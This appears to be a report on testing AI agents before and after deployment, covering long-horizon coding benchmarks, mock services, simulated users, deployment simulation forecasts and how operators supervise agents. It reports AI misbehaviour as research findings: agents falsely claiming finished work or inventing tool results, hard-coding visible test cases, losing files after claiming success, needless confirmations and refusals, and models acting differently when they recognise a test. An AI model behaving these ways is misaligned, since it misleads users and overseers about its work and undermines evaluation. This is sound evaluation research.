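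The score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR ÷ (P + R), which is low if either is low. *Recall* is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. *Precision* is (fixed + 1) ÷ (fixed + broken + 1), so it falls as the agent breaks tests that should still pass. An agent that fixes eight of ten required tests and breaks 24 others has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.27, so it scores 0.41.

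Leading agents scored above 80% on separate milestones. In continuous work, the best of 15 combinations of model and harness scored 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding the requested features but broke older behaviour faster than they repaired it. In *EvoClaw*, a post that uses the benchmark's earlier name, Deng and Chen extrapolated the trend and estimated that even the strongest agent would level off at about 45%.

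No agent completed more than 13.37% of the milestones, which is a stricter measure than the 38% score. A single mistake can also lower that score a lot. An average milestone has 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour, so an error in widely used code can break hundreds of tests at once. The error may then lower the scores of later milestones until the agent fixes it.

The models in that study date from early 2026 or before. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked its work after every request, but the agent was not told the results.

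The ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (66.7%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39.2%). A chain counted as complete if the final code passed every hidden test, even if the agent had broken something and later repaired it. Excluding chains with such repairs, the average was 39%.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of length because one is a share of requests and the other a share of chains. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of completing each request, it would complete all 20 only 36% of the time, even if earlier mistakes never made later work harder. It is fairer to compare individual requests, and the agents completed an average of 74% of those within the chains.

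Later requests in a chain might be harder, so Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same requests on the developers' code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code with an undetected mistake. The extra failures were not explained just by an agent having written the code, since agents did almost as well on agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point.

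If the operator intends to leave the agent's work unchecked, the test suite needs cases that start from the agent's own unchecked work. Conditions are much closer to those of an ordinary benchmark when the operator tries out each change before making the next request. Even a little checking helps. When the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair its work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

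Both studies used coding agents, and many of the BOBA projects are small. A personal agent could build on its mistakes in the same way, for instance by filing a contract under the wrong client and later quoting from it in a letter. But a coding study can't show how often that would happen.

### Cases the developer has already seen

A suite can include the right situations and still give a misleading result if the agent's builder has adjusted it to pass those particular cases. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking coding agents to build other agents. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent received a written description of what a customer wanted, such as an agent that translates scientific papers, and had to build it from scratch. The coding agent could test its work on two visible cases. The team then graded the finished agent on six cases the coding agent had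 never seen.

In eleven attempts, the finished agent scored at least 90 on the visible cases, but these agents averaged 9.9 out of 100 on the held-out cases. The held-out scores include partial credit, so the agents earned about a tenth of the available marks but did not necessarily pass a tenth of the cases.

Memorising the visible cases explains only part of this gap. One builder wrote its two visible cases directly into the agent's code, but the held-out cases also tested requirements that appeared only in the written description. Many of the agents also didn't work at all. Across the ten tasks, 58.1% of the held-out runs that the team traced failed a basic check, usually because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

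Five other tasks, in which the coding agent had to improve an existing agent, allow a cleaner comparison because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In one version, the coding agent had added instructions for each visible category of task and used keywords to choose between them. That version gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones. Gains are normally somewhat smaller on held-out cases, because the team kept whichever version had scored highest on the visible cases, and luck contributes to any highest score.

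Visible cases still helped the builders. In a small experiment with two tasks, agents built without examples averaged 0.0 and 4.2, compared with 34.3 and 33.5 for those built with two examples. Four examples brought no further improvement.

Operators run the same risk when they edit an agent's instructions until it passes their own test suite. They should set some cases aside, test on them only when a version seems finished, and replace any they later use to fix a fault. The reserved cases should include situations that the other cases don't cover.

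### Where the cases come from

Operators can take test cases from real sessions, build them from reported failures or invent them. Real sessions are the best source for an operational profile, which gives the share of use that each kind of task accounts for, but turning sessions into test cases changes those shares.

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) describes how Meta made a benchmark called Harvest from its developers' sessions with a coding assistant. Each case uses the developer's exact words. Many requests refer to internal tools without explaining them, or ask the agent to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code. Public benchmarks taken from GitHub issues rarely include such requests, because people write issues for other people to read. Most Harvest tasks also use languages other than Python, the only language in SWE-bench Verified.

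An automatic process reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. It kept a change only if it came from a single conversation with a single request, a reviewer had approved it and it had been merged into the company's code. Each change also had to be cleanly reversible in the current code and checkable with a test that failed without it. A language model removed requests that tests can't check, such as those for explanations or documentation.

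Each of these filters has a good reason, but together they remove much of what an operator would want to know about, including abandoned sessions and requests that took several rounds to clarify. The five models Meta tested solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the remaining tasks. Those rates don't measure how often the assistant succeeds in everyday use, because the filters changed the mix of tasks. An operator who builds a suite this way should count what each filter removed, then write separate cases for the missing kinds of work.

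Harvest also has to be rebuilt regularly, because Meta's code and tools change and old tasks stop working. Rebuilding keeps the suite close to current use, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, since a change could come from the agent or from the tasks.

A personal agent's real sessions contain private mail and files, so its developer may have no right to reuse them. An owner can more easily record only the relevant features, such as mailbox size and the kind of request, and build an artificial case that matches them.

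Reported failures are a better source of difficult cases. Dai and colleagues collected 400 from the public issue pages of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three command-line coding agents. In one, a user asked Gemini CLI to move some files into a folder. It said it had moved them, found that it hadn't, and eventually said it had lost them. Dai and colleagues reduced the reports to the patterns and actions mentioned earlier, then turned the 647 compatible pairs into test cases based on one Python project, Click.

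Every case ran once with each of five combinations of agent and model. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 runs, and two reviewers confirmed 642 of them as real anomalies, classing 134 as critical and 368 as minor. The 642 are about 20% of the 3,235 runs, but that isn't an estimate of how often the agents fail in use, because the cases came from past failures and were designed to stress the agents. The models were also small, and most were from 2025 or earlier.

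The results suggest that changing the model can change which cases fail. With Claude Code, 41 cases led to a critical anomaly with at least one of two models, but only four did with both. Each case ran only once per model, so chance probably explains some of the difference. Even so, an operator who retested only the cases that the old model had failed could miss most of the new model's critical failures.

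Users report only the failures they notice and think are worth reporting. They are less likely to report silent failures, such as a missing email that nobody looks for. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

The third source is cases invented by experts, the only source available for situations that haven't happened yet. Before an operator lets a mail agent send messages, there are no logs of it sending them, so someone has to imagine what could go wrong. A security specialist can write an email with hidden instructions without waiting for an attacker to send one. But invented cases don't show how often each situation occurs in use, and they include only what the expert thought of.

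### Starting with a small suite

Anthropic recommends starting small, with 20–50 simple tasks taken from real failures. It suggests looking first at the checks developers already do by hand, then at bug reports and support requests, prioritizing the failures that affect users most.

A small suite is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If a new prompt reduces an agent's success rate from 90% to 50%, a suite of 30 cases should go from about 27 passes to 15, which is hard to overlook. A drop from 90% to 87% would mean only one fewer pass, which the operator couldn't distinguish from chance. Anthropic therefore expects more mature agents to need larger and harder suites.

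A small suite is good for finding serious faults and noticing when a change brings an old one back. It doesn't measure how often an agent fails in use, because cases taken from past failures aren't a random sample. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real usage.

Anthropic also advises including cases where the agent should not perform the tested behaviour. When it tested web search in Claude, it used both questions that needed a search and questions the model could answer from memory, because testing only questions that needed a search could have produced an assistant that searched for almost everything. Similarly, the rule that a mail agent must delete whatever the user has approved guards against an agent that never deletes anything.

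Once an agent reliably passes its difficult cases, Anthropic moves them into a *regression suite*. The team runs this suite after every change and expects the agent to pass nearly all of it. These cases no longer help find new weaknesses, so the operator needs to keep adding situations from actual use.

### Estimating what is still missing

An operator who keeps adding situations needs some way to tell when to stop. One useful test comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is now called the *Good–Turing estimate*. It uses the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once to estimate how much of future use will be of kinds that haven't turned up at all:

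share of use in unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ sessions observed

If we remove one session at random from the records, its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the only session of that kind. The chance of this is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. The next new session is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the chance that its kind hasn't been seen before is about the same.

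Suppose an operator sorts 500 randomly chosen sessions into 40 kinds, and 15 of those kinds appear only once. Dividing 15 by 500 gives an estimate that about 3% of future sessions will be of a kind that isn't in the records. With numbers this small, the true share could easily be from 1% to 5%.

The operational profile shows whether 3% is small enough. If the agent fails in 30% of unfamiliar situations, the unseen kinds of situation add about 0.9 percentage points to its failure rate. If it always fails in them, they add 3 points. An operator who can tolerate a total failure rate of 1% should therefore keep looking for new kinds. If only eight kinds have appeared exactly once after 2,000 sessions, the estimate falls to 0.4%. Even if the agent always failed in the unseen kinds, they would then add less than half of the tolerated 1%.

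The estimate depends on how finely the operator divides the sessions. It will be close to 100% if every mailbox size counts as a separate kind, because almost every session is then unique, and close to zero if all mail counts as one kind. A sensible division separates situations expected to have different failure rates, such as mailboxes above and below the size that triggers compaction. The operator should choose the division before looking at the count, since it would be easy to merge a few categories afterwards to get a better number.

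The estimate also assumes that future use will resemble the sessions observed, so an estimate based on Yue's toy inbox would not have helped with her real inbox. Even when a situation appears in the records, the suite does not cover it until someone writes the cases.

Whether a suite covers enough situations therefore depends on how the operator will use the agent and how much failure is acceptable. In the first example, suppose large existing state grows from 5% to 20% of use while routine work shrinks from 80% to 65%. The deployed failure rate rises from 3.8% to about 8.2%, although the agent hasn't changed and every measured rate is still correct. A suite that was adequate before this change may no longer be enough to judge whether the agent is ready.

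How many cases a suite needs depends on what the agent can do. To show that failures are below 10% in each of 40 kinds of situation, an operator needs about 29 independent cases of each kind without a failure, or 1,160 in total. Lowering the limit to 1% raises the total to about 12,000. An operator whose agent can only write drafts may need fewer than 1,160.

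## Making tests realistic and checking their forecasts

An operator who knows which situations to test still needs a safe place to test them. A mail agent working on a real mailbox can delete real mail, as Yue's did. It can do no harm on an invented mailbox, but it may behave differently there than it would in real use.

AI developers face the same dilemma before they release a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that rebuilding everything an agent depends on outside the conversation can be practically impossible. But testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harms the test is supposed to forecast, such as leaks of sensitive information or damaging changes.

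Testers who choose a simulation have to check how closely it resembles real use and, separately, whether its results match what the agent later does.

### Mock services

A *mock service* is a program that accepts the same requests as a real service, such as Gmail, but keeps everything in its own database. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built five for *ClawsBench*, imitating Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. An email that an agent sends through the mock Gmail never leaves the database.

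Before each task, the test software saves a *snapshot*, a complete copy of the database. Restoring the snapshot lets every run start from the same mailbox. Comparing the database before and after a run shows which messages the agent sent or deleted.

To check the mocks, the team recorded requests to real accounts and the replies, then tested whether the mocks replied in the same way. The tests compared the fields in each reply, the type of value in each field and the changes each request caused. They exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug, which the team fixed. The finished set has 328 of these tests.

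The mocks still don't simulate slow responses, limits on how many requests an agent may send, or two people changing a document at once. The team can't confirm that simpler mocks would have given different scores, so it isn't clear how realistic a test needs to be.

One unrealistic detail did affect the results. The mocks displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", which led GPT-5.4 running in OpenClaw to refuse 39 runs across 21 tasks. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, the same model continued despite the warning. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of the six models on OpenClaw, at 7%, and Li and colleagues attribute part of that to its refusals. An agent using the real Gmail would not encounter this warning.

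A harness that lacks something the operator would normally supply can also make an agent look safer than it is. On OpenClaw, agents without instructions for the five services took unsafe actions in at most 4% of runs on the 24 safety tasks, but completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks. With full instructions, they took unsafe actions in 7–23% of the safety runs and completed 39–63% of the ordinary tasks. The unsafe-action rates don't forecast everyday behaviour, because the team wrote the safety tasks to elicit violations.

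Building mocks by hand is slow. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to generate test environments, and produced 1,040 of them for about $80. Its software checks that each environment is well formed, includes everything the tester asked for and can be solved. The generated environments matched or exceeded human-written ones in coherence and clarity, but a coherent mailbox can still be unlike anyone's real one. The mock services also fail at random on 25% of calls. This is useful for testing how agents recover, but real services presumably fail far less often.

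### Simulated users

Agents also need someone to answer their questions during a test. A fixed script can't answer questions that nobody anticipated, so testers often have a language model play the user. The model may omit a requirement, add a new one or approve something the real user would have refused.

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by letting the language model choose only the simulated user's wording. Each case combines an existing coding task with a particular user, such as a student who wants explanations or a shop owner who can't install software. The team decides in advance what extra requirements the user has, when to reveal them and what counts as meeting them. During the run, a program called the controller enforces these decisions, and the simulated user can't add a requirement or grant a permission on its own.

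To pass, the agent must leave the software working and meet the user's requirements. In one run, it gave a shop owner a patch, a preview and scripts for undoing the change. It then tested the undo scripts, which removed the patch. The conversation had gone well, but the project was unchanged at the final check.

GPT-6 Astra did best on the 100 public cases, passing 48%. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 19%, compared with 45% when the user had no personal requirements. That difference probably overstates how much such users add to the difficulty, because the team, when choosing the cases, looked for tasks that Luna could solve in their original form but not with the added user. Luna also played the user and judged the results.

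The team checked several parts of the simulation separately:

- **Delivery.** In 60 completed runs from one group of tasks, the agent received the full text of the original problem report every time.
- **Programmed checks.** A program that checks the format of the agent's final report gave the right verdict on all 133 prepared examples, including ten where the right verdict was that evidence was missing.
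- **Model judges.** When the judge voted three times on the same evidence, its votes differed in 9 of 36 decisions about one coding agent and in 6 of 73 about another. Unanimous votes could still be wrong.

A simulated user can also waste an agent's time. In one run, the agent had added the missing code and its tests passed, but the simulated user kept citing an empty list of changes and asking for new evidence. The agent spent three more turns checking finished work, so counting turns would have understated its efficiency.

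These checks show that the simulation mostly followed its own rules in the cases examined. They don't show whether the simulated students and shop owners behave like real ones, which Wang and colleagues say needs separate validation.

### Measuring predictive validity

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which test results agree with behaviour later observed in deployment. Realism is a reason to expect agreement, but an operator has to compare forecasts with outcomes to find out. There are four steps:

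1. Use the test to forecast how often each behaviour will occur, and freeze both the forecast and the grader.
2. Deploy the agent.
3. Apply the same grader to a random sample of real sessions.
4. Compare the forecast with the observed rate.

Freezing the forecast matters because someone who knows the outcome can easily favour whichever version of the test fits it. The grader also has to stay the same, or a difference between the rates might come from the grading.

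The comparison has two parts. *Direction* is whether the behaviour became more or less common than with the previous version, as forecast. For the rate itself, a convenient measure is the factor by which the forecast missed:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

Suppose a mail agent's previous version deleted mail without approval in 50 of every 10,000 sessions. The operator forecasts 20 for the new version, and the actual figure is 35. The operator correctly predicted a decrease but was off by a factor of 1.75 (35 ÷ 20). An operator who assumed no change would have been off by a factor of only 1.43 (50 ÷ 35). A forecast of the rate is useful only if it is more accurate than a simple assumption such as no change.

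Small operators can't check forecasts of rare failures. At a rate of 35 failures per 10,000 sessions, an operator with 500 sessions should expect fewer than two failures and has about a 17% chance of seeing none. It could still check forecasts of common events, such as users correcting the agent.

Usage may also change between the two versions for reasons unrelated to the agent. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by giving each version to a random group of users at the same time. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) uses such experiments to check forecasts of how a new version of a tool-using assistant will affect user engagement. It finalises the forecasts before any users in the experiment see the new version. It also distinguishes three reasons a forecast could be wrong: the test may measure something other than the outcome the company cares about, the grader may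 misjudge the new version, or the test cases may not match actual use.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested forecasts of unwanted behaviour in ChatGPT. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, replays real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
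2. Have the new model write the next response, in software that resembles the real product.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader for each kind, and use its rate in the simulation as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and report how good the forecasts were.

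Because the sample is random, common situations appear in it about as often as they do in use. The operator doesn't have to weight each kind of situation by its share of use, as they must with a handwritten suite.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file.

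The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 models graded only the last response in each conversation.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes couldn't influence the final forecasts. The comparisons for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

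### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at forecasting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, did so for 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right for 20 of 27 rates and the existing test for 16.

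Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were about extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't show a change, although the real rate changed in all three cases. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, the release whose forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The simulation got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two right.

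The rates were harder to forecast. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, the median error across the three releases was a factor of 1.5. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were much better or worse than that:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate per 100,000 responses | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
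|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. An operator comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behaviour to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

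Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depended on how probable each forecast made the observed number of failures, so it heavily penalised forecasts that were far too low.

The simulation predicted the rate more closely than the no-change assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

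Across 60 forecasts from the three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But assuming no change would probably also give a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others (GPT-5.4 made up facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content).

The team showed afterwards that Step 3, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind that the team knew of in those releases, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that the search would find others.

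### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running the simulation again on conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. If A is the original forecast and B is the simulated rate on these newer conversations, then:

A ÷ actual rate = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ actual rate)

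The same model and software produced A and B, so A ÷ B measures the effect of changed use. B and the actual rate involve the same model and the same kind of use, so B ÷ actual rate measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can cancel out. If changed use doubled the forecast and the simulated environment halved it, the forecast would match the actual rate despite both errors.

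The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating the simulated responses with different software from the real product. The team has since corrected this, but these forecasts don't measure how much the correction helps.

Changes in how people use a model still matter. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Part of that weekly variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions during a deployment, but it still suggests that using only the most recent conversations might give better forecasts than the longer sampling period the team chose.

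### Whether the model recognises the test

A forecast can also fail if the model behaves differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when a separate copy of GPT-5.2 was asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
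| Model's written reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Model's written reasoning considered how it was being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition, and tests that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. They were easy to recognise as tests from features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

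A model can recognise a test when asked without having thought about it while working. GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-bench run as a test, but its reasoning during those runs never mentioned a test of its alignment. Thoughts about oversight were most common in the tests for scheming and cheating, where the monitoring model also judged that they strongly influenced GPT-5.2's behaviour. Good behaviour in those tests is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

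The simulated conversations were very hard to tell from real ones, which is unsurprising because everything except the last response was real. The contrast with traditional tests is harder to interpret because the real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded coding agents, while several of the tests consisted of coding tasks. GPT-5.2 might also have classified some real coding work as a test.

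Copying the wording and clutter of real sessions should help operators make their own test suites more realistic. A mailbox containing ten messages from "Test User" reveals to an agent that it is being tested, and a request much tidier than the ones real users write might do the same.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the conversation contains most of what the model needs. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files, servers and websites that have since changed.

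Williams and colleagues tried to solve this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5 and had another model imitate the results of its tool calls. To make the imitations more realistic, they gave that model four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, where it could actually run commands that didn't need the network
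- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed a judge model based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of the four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had improved the instructions for both models over eight rounds, but another judge might still notice something this one missed.

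When the team replayed sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real sessions, which is evidence that the simulated tools weren't distorting the results much. The team also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but it doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved once employees were using it. All the comparisons of forecast and actual rates across releases come from chat.

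A realistic simulation of an agent can still give a poor forecast. Suppose a tool fails in one session in 1,000, and the agent does something harmful whenever this happens. A simulation in which the tool never fails would look real in 999 comparisons out of 1,000, but it would forecast no harm. The team says unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, which is one reason it let the imitating model see the failures in the original session.

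### What replay can't forecast

The forecasts depend on the graders' accuracy. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release, some of its mistakes cancel out when the two are compared. If it misses half of all violations both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect while the true rate is twice as high. Some kinds of dishonesty are also hard to detect without the model's written reasoning, and future models may reason less openly.

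Replay relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one. That becomes less likely if the new model is more capable or has new tools. If a mail agent gains the ability to make payments, there are no past payments to replay, so the operator has to invent test cases and perhaps release the agent to a few users first.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Extrapolating from near misses might extend that range, but the company still recommends separate tests for rare and severe failures.

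The method also replaces only one response. In the team's early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but it might for coding agents, which can build on their own mistakes over a long project.

Finally, the method requires real conversations, and outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. The team therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations missed the actual rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less often. Public data is therefore somewhat useful for chat, but the team didn't test whether a similar collection would work for agents.

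Operators have an advantage over outside researchers because they may have logs of their own agent. Before an update, an operator could replay a few hundred past requests on restored snapshots and compare the old and new versions. A sample that small won't reveal rare failures, but it would show whether the new version had started to ignore a common instruction.

### Offline scores and live results at coding companies

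Companies that make coding products can compare test scores with how developers react to the product. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, builds its own benchmark from its engineers' real sessions. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that the benchmark's rankings of models match developers' experience more closely than those of public benchmarks. This is the company's own claim, and it charts the comparison without explaining exactly how it combined the measures from live use. Cursor also changes the benchmark regularly. The comparison was for version 3, and Cursor has since published version 4.1.

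Jain also says that live experiments reveal problems the benchmark misses, such as work that passes a grader but developers like less. Microsoft had a similar experience with GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which propose a developer's next edit and can be correct but unwelcome when they appear. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that offline benchmarks didn't perfectly predict the results of live experiments.

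Some of what matters to users lies outside the model. In one experiment, Microsoft kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing suggestions that the developer had already ignored, and developers dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. In another, a new model and editor changes reduced dismissals by 10.1%, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A benchmark that tested only the model would have missed the first improvement. However, inline suggestions are much simpler than agents' work, so these figures don't apply to agents.

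*CodeReviewBench* (2026) gives a more direct comparison for AI code review tools. Its offline part has 50 pull requests for which experts listed the real problems. Its online part uses developers' responses to the tools' comments on more than 500,000 pull requests. *Precision* here is the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile, and the *F1 score* combines precision with the share of real problems the tool found.

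The offline and online rankings by precision were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the F1 score, the correlation was −0.05, so a buyer could have learned almost nothing about a tool's F1 ranking in use from its offline F1 score. The two parts define a correct comment differently, and each project in the online part used only one tool, so differences between projects may have contributed to the mismatch. Still, both offline scores came from the same 50 pull requests and only precision carried over to real use, so an operator has to check each score separately before relying on it.

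## How operators judge readiness at present

Many teams that already run agents have no test scores to compare with live results, as Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and six running a pilot. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every survey question was optional, so the sample sizes differ:

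| Finding | Share | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A language model judges the work | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| Fixed rules check the work | 42% | 31 survey responses |
| The agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The agent takes fewer than five | 47% | 60 survey responses |

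Respondents could name several ways of checking, so those three shares add up to more than 100%.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which here means any curated set of tasks with expected outputs, public or private. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and *A/B tests*, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one wrote its set from scratch with expert labels, and four built theirs from existing test cases, logs or support tickets.

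These shares are rough. Only 31 people described their checking, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share relying on human checks could be from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because the researchers found interviewees through their professional network and its contacts, and advertised the survey at events run by or linked to the University of California, Berkeley, in an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

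The data are from April to November 2025, and agents have changed a lot since. Pan and colleagues offer the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The main analysis covers only agents that reached users, so it can't show whether these methods work better than those used for agents that failed.

### Limits in place of tests

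The interviewed teams had practical reasons for not building test sets. Regulated fields had little public data, and collecting and labelling their own took some teams months. Others customised the agent so heavily for each client that one set of cases wouldn't have suited every client.

For some work, it also takes time to find out whether the agent was right. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The team learns of a mistake only later, when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Coding agents were a rare exception to this delay in feedback.

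Reliability was nevertheless the practitioners' main problem, which raises the question of how their agents got into use at all. Pan and colleagues' answer is that teams restricted what the agents could do:

- One agent investigates faults in a live service but can't change anything. It writes bug reports for engineers to review.
- Agents that can change things do so in an isolated copy, and the changes must pass automatic checks before they reach the real system.
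- An agent gets only the access rights of the person using it.
- A team releases the agent to its own employees first, since their mistakes cost less and experts are nearby.

Sixteen of the 20 teams also had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

Limiting what an agent can do is a reasonable way to make up for weak evaluation. If an agent can only write bug reports, a bad one wastes an engineer's time, so the team can accept a failure rate it has measured poorly. But limiting the number of steps doesn't necessarily limit harm, because an agent can send a payment in one step or search a document archive for 50 steps without doing any damage.

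The approach also leaves a team poorly prepared for change. A year of good bug reports doesn't show what the agent would do if it were allowed to repair the service. Some teams kept older models running because newer ones broke their agents' workflows. Without a fixed set of test cases, teams can't easily find such faults before users do.

Many of these limits depend on a person who reads the agent's work and notices its mistakes. The survey counted how many teams rely on such reviewers, but not how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

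### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents, using millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which customers build Claude into their own software. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual tool calls in the API data.

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The measure is imperfect because a faster model finishes the same work sooner without being any less autonomous.

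New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, that rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes both changes to people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

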